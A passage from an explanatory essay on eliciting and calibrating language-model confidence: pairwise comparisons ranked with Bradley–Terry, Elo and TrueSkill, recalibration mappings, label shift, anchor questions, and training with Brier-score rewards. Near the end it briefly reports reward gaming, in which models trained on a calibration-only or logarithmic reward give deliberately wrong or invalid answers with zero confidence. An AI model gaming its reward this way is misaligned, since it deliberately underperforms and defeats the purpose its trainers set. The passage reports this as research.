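This is 0.06 in the independent case above and 0.62 in the other. The value of $c$ has to come from questions similar to those the user will ask. The 87% for Colombian law comes from multiple-choice questions, where models have few ways to be wrong. On open questions, $c$ is probably lower on average, but it could be close to 1 on a question with one popular misconception.

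## Asking which of two answers the model is surer of

Language models often state the same confidence for many of their answers. In a study by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 gave 0.9 for half of its answers across 12 datasets. Their later method, from 2025, shows the model two questions with its own answers and asks which one it is more confident it answered correctly, rather than asking for a number. Combining many of these choices gives a ranking of all the answers.

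Psychologists use the same idea under the name "confidence forced choice". In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people searched two images for a small target and then said which search they felt surer about. This let the researchers compare confidence in the two searches directly, without asking people to rate a feeling on an arbitrary scale. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* explains that a habit of favouring the first or second option doesn't bias the result, as long as the order is random.

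### The procedure

The model first answers every question once at a temperature of zero. A program then pairs each question with another drawn at random from the same dataset and shows the model both questions with its answers. The prompt includes the question, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model must pick one, since the required reply has no option for a tie. The program repeats this up to 15 times per question, with a new randomly drawn question each time.

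For 250 questions, that makes 3,750 comparisons, about 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs. The researchers count this as 15 calls per question, but each comparison involves two questions, so a question takes part in about 30 comparisons on average. The result is a list of winners and losers, as in a chess tournament.

### Turning choices into scores

The share of comparisons that a question wins would be a poor score, because it depends on which opponents the question happened to meet. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each question $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that

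$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Suppose question A beats question B in three of four comparisons. This record is most likely when $s_A/(s_A+s_B)=3/4$, which makes A three times as strong as B. If B also beats C in three of four comparisons, A is nine times as strong as C. The predicted chance that A beats C is then 9/10, even if the two have never been compared.

With hundreds of questions, a computer has to find the strengths by repeated adjustment. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks language models by their performance as judges, uses the standard update

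$$s_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i}{\sum_k n_{ik}/(s_i+s_k)}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins and $n_{ik}$ the number of meetings between $i$ and $k$. If A and B both start at 1, the first update gives $3/(4/2)=1.5$ for A and $1/(4/2)=0.5$ for B, which is already the right ratio. A question that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength. Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the squares of the log-strengths.

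Elo rating comes from chess. Every question starts with a score of 1,000. If the model then picks question $w$ over question $l$, the chance that Elo gave $w$ beforehand is

$$P_w=\frac{1}{1+10^{(S_l-S_w)/K}}$$

and the new scores are

$$S_w\leftarrow S_w+K(1-P_w),\qquad S_l\leftarrow S_l-K(1-P_w)$$

An expected win changes the scores little, and an upset changes them a lot. (These formulas follow the algorithm that Shrivastava and colleagues print. The equation in their main text has the two scores the wrong way round, which would give the higher-rated question the smaller chance of winning.)

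With $K=400$, their default, Elo gives the same chance of winning as Bradley–Terry when $S$ equals $400\log_{10}s$ plus a constant. A question three times as strong as another therefore has an Elo score 191 points higher. Bradley–Terry fits all the comparisons at once, while Elo updates after each one, so Elo scores depend on the order of the comparisons. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses Bradley–Terry alongside Elo for this reason.

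The order of the comparisons can greatly affect Elo scores. Suppose A beats B once and then B beats A once. Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. Elo with $K=400$ moves them to 1,200 and 800 after the first comparison and to 836 and 1,164 after the second, so B leads by 327 points only because it won last. The printed algorithm uses $K$ both as the scale of the scores and as the size of each step. Chess federations use much smaller steps, often between 10 and 40. With a step of 20 and the same scale, B's lead would be about one point.

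TrueSkill, another system for ranking players of competitive games, gives each question a normal distribution instead of a single score. Each distribution starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. After a first comparison, the winner's mean rises to about 29, the loser's falls to about 21, and both standard deviations shrink to about 7.2. With more comparisons, a question's distribution narrows and each new result moves it less. The standard deviation describes uncertainty about the question's place in the ranking, not about whether its answer is right.

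Whichever method they use, Shrivastava and colleagues finally rescale the scores so that the highest in the batch becomes 1 and the lowest 0.

### Results on 14 datasets

The researchers tested five models on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets, which covered science, medicine, law, ethics and commonsense reasoning. One baseline was the confidence the model stated with its answer, as a number. The other was a form of self-consistency that Xiong, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023. It samples 15 answers with stated confidences and combines them into one answer and one score, and it used as many calls per question as the comparisons did. The table shows averages over the 14 datasets, with TrueSkill as the ranking method.

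| Model | Area under selective accuracy: stated number | Area: self-consistency | Area: comparisons | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
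| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Shrivastava and colleagues report average gains in area of 3.5 points over stated numbers and 1.7 points over self-consistency. These figures use the best of the three ranking methods for each model, which favours comparisons only slightly, since using TrueSkill for every model still gives gains of 3.5 and 1.6 points. They also tuned the ranking methods on 100 questions with known answers wherever a dataset had enough to spare.

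The gain over stated numbers is convincing because it appears in all five models and on both measures. The gain over self-consistency is much less convincing. It is 4.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B but averages only 0.9 for the other four models. On AUROC, self-consistency does better for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without Llama, the two methods have nearly the same average AUROC, about 0.73. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

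Self-consistency chooses its own answers from the samples, so part of the difference in area may come from accuracy rather than the confidence scores. For Llama, self-consistency raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.774 but the area by only 1.2 points. Such a large improvement in ranking should have raised the area more, unless the answers had become less accurate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 1.1 points over its stated numbers, which already gave the largest area of any model. On college chemistry, comparisons beat self-consistency for all five models; Llama's area was 0.751 with comparisons and 0.486 with self-consistency. Self-consistency did better for all five on CommonsenseQA, and for all but Claude on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions. Every dataset was multiple-choice, so the study doesn't show how well comparisons work when a model has to write its own answer.

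### What the choice depends on

Shrivastava and colleagues removed the answers from the prompt to test whether the model needs to see them. GPT-4o's area with Elo fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, but it still ranked questions nearly as well as it did with its stated numbers, which gave 84.0%. Some of the drop may come from the wording, because they also asked it which question was "more difficult" instead of which it was surer of.

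Asking for written reasoning didn't help: the area fell slightly, to 86.8%, and GPT-4o sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers. More comparisons helped, at least for Llama. With 5, 10 and 15 calls per question, Llama's gains over self-consistency were 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points, and GPT-4o's were 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8. Self-consistency was given a matching number of calls at each setting, so these gains don't show how much the ranking itself improved.

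A model could make sensible choices by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone, without any information about itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examined cases where one model said it could solve a problem and another said it couldn't, and checked whether the first did better. It concludes that almost all of the calibration is shared between models. A ranking by general difficulty still helps find wrong answers, because it puts many of them near the bottom. But it will miss errors on questions that look easy, such as those with a popular wrong answer, which may be one reason for the weaker results on TruthfulQA.

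### Tests on other models and tasks

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The model chose before answering either question. Among the pairs where it got exactly one question right, the researchers measured how often it had picked that question. This share is directly comparable to the AUROC of stated confidence numbers.

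| Dataset | Stated number | Single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparisons did better on four datasets and worse on two, with the largest loss again on TruthfulQA. The task was harder than the original in two ways, because the model didn't see its answers and each figure reflects single choices instead of a ranking built from many. It was easier in another, because the researchers only used pairs of questions whose self-consistency differed under repeated sampling, which leaves out many close calls.

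Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on each task. Training on stated numbers didn't reliably improve its comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve its stated numbers. They conclude that the model learns a separate routine for each task. After training on the first three datasets, its stated numbers had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83 on those datasets, while its comparisons had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.74 and 0.81. Comparisons may therefore have little advantage if one can train the model to state better numbers.

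The closest tests on 2026 models involve related tasks. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super, judge how difficult medical exam questions are for human candidates, either by comparing questions or by rating them from 0 to 100. (This is not the group behind the 2023 self-consistency method.) Across the six models and two exams, comparisons correlated better with actual difficulty than ratings did in 11 of 12 cases. For Gemma 4, the correlations on the two exams were 0.424 and 0.439 with comparisons, and 0.349 and 0.411 with ratings.

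However, the comparisons took about 40 calls per question, while a rating took one. When the researchers allowed only five comparisons per question, comparisons still did better than ratings in 9 of 12 cases, but Gemma 4's result on the second exam fell to 0.402, below that of its single rating. On the questions held back for testing, single ratings from Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, had correlations of 0.443 and 0.488. Gemma 4's comparisons, combined with simple features such as question length, reached 0.425 and 0.450.

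*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer failure. GPT-5.2 proposed matches in a task based on Reddit data about films and gave each a confidence score. GPT-5 mini then ran 15 rounds of comparisons between the proposed matches. When the researchers required 90% of the accepted matches to be right, ranking by GPT-5.2's confidence found 8.7% of all true matches, and ranking by comparisons found 3.6%. This isn't a fair test of the two ways of asking, because the two models differ so much in ability, but it suggests that comparisons by a weaker model may be no substitute for a direct judgment by a stronger one.

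### Comparisons don't fix the level

A ranking doesn't indicate how many of the answers are right. In Bradley–Terry, this follows from writing each strength as $s_i=e^{\theta_i}$:

$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The probability of each comparison's outcome depends only on the difference $\theta_i-\theta_j$. Adding the same constant to every log-strength leaves all the differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant.

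The table uses two batches of three questions to show what this means for accuracy in the most favourable case, where a question's strength equals the odds that its answer is right, $\mu/(1-\mu)$.

| Question | $\mu$, hard batch | Odds, hard batch | $\mu$, easy batch | Odds, easy batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 34.0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 14.6 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 3.8 |

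The model gets 30% of the hard batch right on average and 90% of the easy batch. The odds in the easy batch are all 34 times those in the hard one, so both batches have the same ratios between odds. In both, the model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 79% and A over C 90%, so you can't tell from the choices alone which batch produced them.

The problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry. A model that always picks the question with the higher $\mu$ will make the same choices in any two batches whose questions have the same order by $\mu$, even if the values differ.

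Each ranking method sets the average level of its scores by convention. The penalty on squared log-strengths makes their average zero. In Elo, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the average score stays at 1,000. The final rescaling gives the top question a 1 and the bottom question a 0 even if the model answered both correctly. A rescaled score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right, and the ECE of these scores has no useful interpretation. To get probabilities, researchers need questions with known answers, which they can use as anchors in the comparisons or to fit a mapping from scores to accuracy.

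The distances between scores are also hard to interpret, because they reflect how consistently the model picks one answer over the other. If a model picks A over B every time, Bradley–Terry puts them far apart, even though the difference in $\mu$ may be tiny.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) shows how easily these scores can mislead. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves most. The paper gave six models multiple-choice programming questions in 37 languages, had them compare their confidence in pairs of questions, and rescaled the resulting Elo and TrueSkill scores to between 0 and 1. It called a model's average score for a language its "perceived performance" and subtracted its accuracy to get overconfidence. By this measure, weak models were overconfident and the strongest, such as GPT-4o, could even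 be underconfident.

The scores can't support that conclusion. A model's average Elo score is the same whether it answers 30% or 90% of the questions correctly. If the researchers rescaled the scores separately for each model, the averages would tend to fall near the middle of the scale. Weak models would then look overconfident and strong ones underconfident, however well each judged its own answers. The comparisons could show whether a model is surer of its answers in the languages where it is more accurate, for example surer in Python than in COBOL.

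The models' stated probabilities were also overconfident in rare languages. Stated probabilities have an absolute level, so this finding doesn't depend on the rescaling. But the supporting statistics appear to contain an error, because the paper gives the same correlation (0.775) and p-value ($1.8\times10^{-8}$) for the analysis across languages and the analysis across models. With only six models, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.07.

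### Contradictory choices

A model may pick A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking agrees with all three choices, so the final order depends partly on how the ranking method resolves the conflict. Shrivastava and colleagues mention that such cycles occasionally occurred but don't say how often.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure of such cycles that dates from the early study of human judges. If a model has compared all pairs of $n$ questions and question $i$ won $w_i$ times, the number of circular triples is

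$$T=\binom n3-\sum_i\binom{w_i}{2}$$

With five questions and a perfect ranking, the wins are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the number of circular triples is $T=10-(6+3+1)=0$. If the bottom question beats the top one, the wins are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and $T=10-(3+3+1)=3$. The coefficient of consistency is $\zeta=1-T/T_{\max}$. Five questions can form at most five circular triples, so this upset lowers $\zeta$ from 1 to 0.4. For large sets, $\zeta$ is about $1-4r$, where $r$ is the share of triples that are circular. A model that chose at random would make a quarter of the triples circular and score about 0.

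When a model has compared only some of the pairs, one can estimate $r$ from the triples in which it has compared all three pairs. The 3,750 comparisons in the confidence study should include about 4,500 such triples per dataset, which is enough for a good estimate.

Pokharel and colleagues had three small models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. They measured $\zeta$ and how similar the final rankings were when they repeated the procedure. Llama 3 8B had the highest $\zeta$ on all four datasets but never the most stable rankings. Qwen2.5 7B had the most stable rankings on all four but the lowest $\zeta$ on three. A model with few contradictions can therefore still produce a different ranking the next time, so both measures are worth checking.

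They also found that $r$ stayed about the same as they added items. They had drawn the smaller sets at random from the full set, so the expected share of circular triples had to stay the same. A Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths predicts that $r$ falls towards zero, but that is because equal spacing makes the range of strengths grow with every added item. The result therefore doesn't show that language models violate Bradley–Terry.

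*Who can we trust?* (2026) provides better evidence of inconsistency. It asked models to judge which of two summaries was better and recorded the probability they gave each choice. These probabilities were often inconsistent with one another. Rankings based only on the winner of each comparison, as in the confidence study, were usually at least as good as rankings from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the probabilities.

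The order of the two questions can also affect the choice. In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini picked the first question 55% of the time, which is a small bias. Xiong and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and found that models made the same choice in only 69% to 86% of cases. When the choices differed, they counted half a win for each question. This removes the bias but doubles the number of comparisons. Consistent choices can still be wrong. On one exam, Gemma 3 27B made the same choice in both orders 82% of the time, but it was right in only 54% of those cases.

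### Cost and dependence on the batch

A model can state its confidence as a number without extra calls, while comparisons need 10 to 15 calls per question, each with two questions in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues found that 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave most models about 95% of the performance they reached with 40. More comparisons did little to help a model that judged poorly. On one exam, the correlation between Gemma 3 27B's judgments and actual difficulty was 0.06 with both 5 and 40 comparisons.

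With too few comparisons, the questions may split into groups with no comparisons between them. Each group then has its own unknown constant, so the scores can't be used to rank a question in one group against a question in another. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which used comparisons to rank texts by how certain they sound, avoids this by giving each of its $N$ texts at least $\log N$ comparisons, which would be about six for 250 questions. It then makes further comparisons between texts with similar ranks, where the order is least clear. It also uses a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, which would suit cases where the model is equally sure of two answers.

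When a user asks only one question, the system has no batch to compare it with. It could keep a bank of old questions for this purpose, but the score would depend on which questions the bank contains. An answer with a 60% chance of being right might rank first among answers to difficult chemistry questions and get a score of 1, or rank last among answers to easy trivia questions and get a 0. Shrivastava and colleagues compared only questions from the same dataset, so their results don't show how well a model can compare its confidence in a chemistry answer with its confidence in a legal one.

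## Turning elicited scores into calibrated probabilities

Recalibration can turn a place in a ranking, the width of an interval or the share of agreeing answers into a probability of being correct, just as it corrects stated confidence. Researchers ask the model questions with known answers, record each answer's score $s$ and whether it was right, and fit a function $g$ so that

$$g(s)\approx\Pr(Z=1\mid S=s)$$

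They can then apply $g$ to the score of any new answer. In Ding's data on GPT-4.1 nano, half of the majority answers were wrong even when at least 80% of the samples agreed, so $g$ should turn an agreement share of 0.9 into about 0.5. For intervals, they can use minus the width as the score, since wider intervals usually go with worse answers. For comparisons, they can use the Bradley–Terry log-strength, as long as the model compared the labelled and new questions in a single batch.

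### Three kinds of mapping

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of being right rise in a straight line with the score. This gives a logistic curve with two fitted parameters, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.5, scores of −1, 0 and 2 have log-odds of −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38, 0.62 and 0.92. The fit picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed marks most likely. At that point the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, which means that

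$$\sum_i\bigl(z_i-g(s_i)\bigr)=0$$

The average fitted probability equals the accuracy on the labelled questions, even if the true relationship between score and accuracy isn't logistic. If the score is a stated confidence, researchers usually convert it to log-odds first. A confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so they cap it at a value such as 99%.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without an intercept, so it is unsuitable for very overconfident models. Dividing positive log-odds by any temperature leaves them positive, so a confidence above 50% always stays above 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this on 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, so if all its stated confidences are above 50%, no temperature can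 bring its ECE below $0.5-0.224=0.276$. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling gave 0.060.

Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve that maps scores to probabilities. Researchers divide the scores into ranges and use the accuracy of the labelled answers in each range as the probability for every answer in it. This works well if answers in the same range have similar chances of being right.

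Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It starts with the accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* describes it as a more flexible version of binning that learns its boundaries from the data. In the example below, accuracy is lower at 70% than at 60%, so the method merges the two scores and gives both the pooled accuracy of 11 out of 20.

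| Stated confidence | Right out of ten | Probability after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 |

### How many labelled questions a mapping needs

A bin of 100 answers at 80% accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. Ten such bins take 1,000 labelled questions. With 200 questions spread over the same ten bins, the standard error is about 9 points, so the correction may be as large as the error it is meant to remove. Platt scaling needs fewer questions because all of them help to determine the same two parameters.

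*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) directly compares four recalibration methods, although its model makes choices and assigns scores instead of answering factual questions. The researchers fitted a separate mapping for each type of decision and counted the labels per type needed to bring the calibration error below 65% of its published level. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Temperature scaling then stopped improving, and with 320 labels per type its error was 0.078, against 0.046 for Platt scaling.

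Results on other tasks mostly fit this pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tested all four methods on confidence scores for question answering. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used larger sets and found that replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

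A mapping can also make good scores worse. Shen fitted each mapping on 200 questions, and the results table shows that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, although the text says they did so in every case. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033 after Platt scaling and to 0.028 after isotonic regression. The model's accuracy there was 91.8%, and at that level an accuracy measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so 200 questions could reliably correct hardly any of the remaining error.

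### What a mapping can't change

Any strictly increasing $g$, such as temperature scaling, preserves the order of the scores. It therefore doesn't change the AUROC or the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers, or of any other fraction. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of ARC-Challenge right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.068 to 0.051, but the resulting probabilities were still almost useless for finding the wrong answers.

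Isotonic regression and binning aren't strictly increasing, because they give several scores the same probability. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. On the labelled questions, merging can only raise the AUROC, since it replaces wrongly ordered pairs with ties. On new questions, it may also erase real differences.

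Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores only if the fitted slope is positive. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted it to P(True) scores for mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B on one dataset, the fitted parameters were −0.30 and 6.02. If the first is the slope, as it appears to be, the mapping reversed the ranking. The model got 94.3% of those problems right, which left few wrong answers for the fit. The mapping still reduced the ECE by 45%, so the ECE alone won't reveal such a reversal.

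Fitting a separate mapping for each subject preserves the order of answers within a subject but can change it between subjects. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 95% of the time in geography and 60% in law, separate mappings will rank those geography answers above those law answers. This can raise the overall AUROC because the mappings use the subject as well as the score.

### When the next batch is harder

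A mapping fitted on one set of questions may be wrong for another. Suppose the earlier curve, whose intercept is 0.5, was fitted on easy questions, and the right intercept for a harder set is −1.5.

| Score | Probability from the old mapping | Actual share right in the harder batch |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

If the three scores are equally common, the ECE in the new batch is 0.35. The ranking is as good as before, but answers assigned a probability of 0.92 are right only 62% of the time.

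Bayes' rule explains where the intercept comes from. Let $\pi$ be the overall accuracy, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the distributions of scores among right and wrong answers. The log-odds at a score $s$ are

$$\log\frac{g(s)}{1-g(s)}=\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the new batch has a different accuracy $\pi'$ but $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the same, which statisticians call label shift, only the last term changes. The slope remains right, and the new intercept is

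$$b'=b+\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The parameters that Ma and colleagues report allow a rough test of this formula. They fitted Platt scaling to P(True) on GSM8K and on GSMHard, which has harder problems of the same kind. The table compares the change in intercept that the formula predicts from the accuracies on the two datasets with the change in the fitted intercept.

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSMHard | Predicted change | Fitted change |
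|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% | 35.0% | −2.16 | −2.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5% | 25.8% | −2.29 | −2.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65.0% | 32.0% | −1.37 | −1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 81.0% | −1.68 | −2.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 70.1% | −1.86 | −1.88 |

The formula is accurate to within 0.15 for three of the five models and badly wrong for Qwen3-8B. When it holds, an estimate of the new accuracy can replace a complete new fit. Marking 50 answers from a batch with 35% accuracy gives the intercept a standard error of about 0.3, so a probability of 0.62 could easily be 0.55 or 0.69.

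A harder batch doesn't need this correction if the scores fall as much as they should on hard questions. The batch then contains more low scores, and the old mapping is still right. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of questions that leaves each question's chance of a right answer unchanged. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the labelled questions that resemble the new ones, which requires that such questions exist. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), about language models that grade other models' work, treats covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses to test, and warns against inferring the type of shift from the failure of one correction.

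Reusing an old mapping unchanged can leave scores worse calibrated than the raw ones. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The mapping fitted on GSM8K, which has easier problems, shifted the GSMHard scores in the right direction but not far enough. It reduced the ECE from 0.62 to about 0.41, while a mapping fitted on GSMHard itself reached 0.06. The GSMHard mapping made far too large a correction on GSM8K, raising the ECE from 0.17 to about 0.36.

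A similar problem arises when confidence thresholds chosen on one factual dataset are used on another. Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge to keep the error rate among accepted answers to at most 20%, then used them on TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on about half of its accepted answers, with or without recalibration, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Labelled answers should therefore come from the same model and the same kind of question as the answers to be assessed.

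### Anchor questions

Anchor questions could supply the absolute level that comparisons lack. An anchor is a question on which the model's expected accuracy $\mu$ is already known, for example from 50 graded answers to it. The model compares its confidence on the anchors with its confidence on the new questions in the same batch. Exam boards similarly use shared questions to put different years' papers on a common scale.

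Suppose one anchor has a $\mu$ of 0.5 and a fitted log-strength of 0.5, and another has a $\mu$ of 0.9 and a log-strength of 1.5. Their log-odds are 0 and 2.2, so the line through them has a slope of 2.2 and an intercept of −1.1. A new question with a log-strength of 1 then has log-odds of 1.1, which is a 75% chance of a correct answer. More anchors would reduce the error and let us check whether a straight line fits.

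Even one anchor can distinguish the hard and easy batches that produced identical choices in the earlier example. If the strengths equal the odds of being right, an anchor with $\mu=0.5$ should beat the top question of the hard batch half the time, but the top question of the easy batch only 3% of the time. A fixed bank of anchors could also provide a probability for a single question from a user.

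Anchor questions must be ranked by how hard they are for the model, because a question that most people find hard may be easy for a model that has seen it in training. Anchors also can't expose a popular misconception, because a model that is sure of its wrong answer will pick that answer over most of the anchors. Neither Shrivastava and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues included anchors in their comparison experiments, so those studies don't report the method's calibration error. For now, the method is best regarded as a reasonable proposal without supporting measurements.

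### Combining several signals

Recalibrating one score can't improve a poor ranking, but adding a second signal can. If two answers both have a stated confidence of 90%, and ten out of ten samples agree with one but only five out of ten with the other, a combined score can separate them. The simplest combination extends Platt scaling to several inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a_1s_1+a_2s_2$$

An early method used a fixed formula with no fitting. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, combined agreement among repeated answers with a test of how firmly the model holds to an answer. It works only for multiple-choice questions. After the model picks an option, the researchers replace the text of that option with "All other options are wrong" and ask again. A model that is committed to its answer should pick the same letter.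 If it picks another option, they remove that option and repeat the question, which produces a chain of preferences. Each option in the chain gets twice the weight of the next, so in a chain of A, C and D, the shares are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The confidence in an answer $y$ is

$$\left(1-\frac{H}{\log M}\right)F(y)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the sampled answers, $M$ is the number of options and $F(y)$ is the average share of $y$ over the chains. Suppose eight of ten samples choose A and two choose C, from four options. If the model sticks to A when tested, but moves from C to A, then $F(A)=0.8+0.2\times\frac13=0.87$, and the confidence in A is $0.64\times0.87=0.55$.

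The formula gives 0.55, which is lower than the agreement share of 0.8. This helps if a model is overconfident, though nothing in the formula makes 0.55 the right probability. On the four datasets tested, Baichuan2 13B's ECE was between 0.05 and 0.08 with this method, compared with 0.11 to 0.37 for its stated numbers. For GPT-4 Turbo, the stated numbers had a lower ECE than this method on three of the four.

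A newer method, *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026), learns how much weight to give each signal. It asks models for an answer and a confidence under five prompts, ranging from cautious to very confident. Since 80% may mean different things under different prompts, it corrects the confidences with a logistic curve that has a separate intercept for each prompt. Each corrected confidence then counts as evidence for its answer, and the remainder as evidence that none of the answers is right.

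Suppose three reports support answer A with corrected confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two support B with 0.6 and 0.5. If all the weights are 1 and each possibility starts with 0.1, the totals are 2.5 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.6 for "none of these". A's share is $2.5/5.3=0.47$. A final Platt scaling step, fitted on labelled questions, turns this share into a probability.

The final step accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it reduced the ECE from 0.428 to 0.028 and left the AUROC at 0.862. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that ignored the stated confidences. It counted how many replies supported each answer, then applied the same final step. This version had a lower ECE than the full method in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The full method had a higher AUROC in six of the nine, but the average gain was only 0.01.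 The stated confidences therefore added little to the answer counts.

All these tests used mathematics problems. The procedure could also work for factual questions, where the model may give several different answers and all may be wrong, but a program would first have to group the answers by meaning. The procedure may be worse there at separating right answers from wrong ones, because arithmetic mistakes tend to produce different wrong numbers, whereas a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it under all five prompts.

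### Training the model to report its confidence

Instead of correcting the reports afterwards, researchers can train the model to give better ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence $q$:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

where $z$ is the usual reward. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

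$$\mathbb E[R]=p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the best report is $q=p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the accuracy term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained on this term alone, accuracy fell to 0%. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another proper score, can cause the same problem even with the accuracy term. Honestly reporting a probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A model trained this way on an artificial guessing game nearly always gave an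 invalid answer with zero confidence. On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't cause this problem, though it was slightly less accurate.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies passages and requires the model to combine facts from two of them. The table also gives averages for six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

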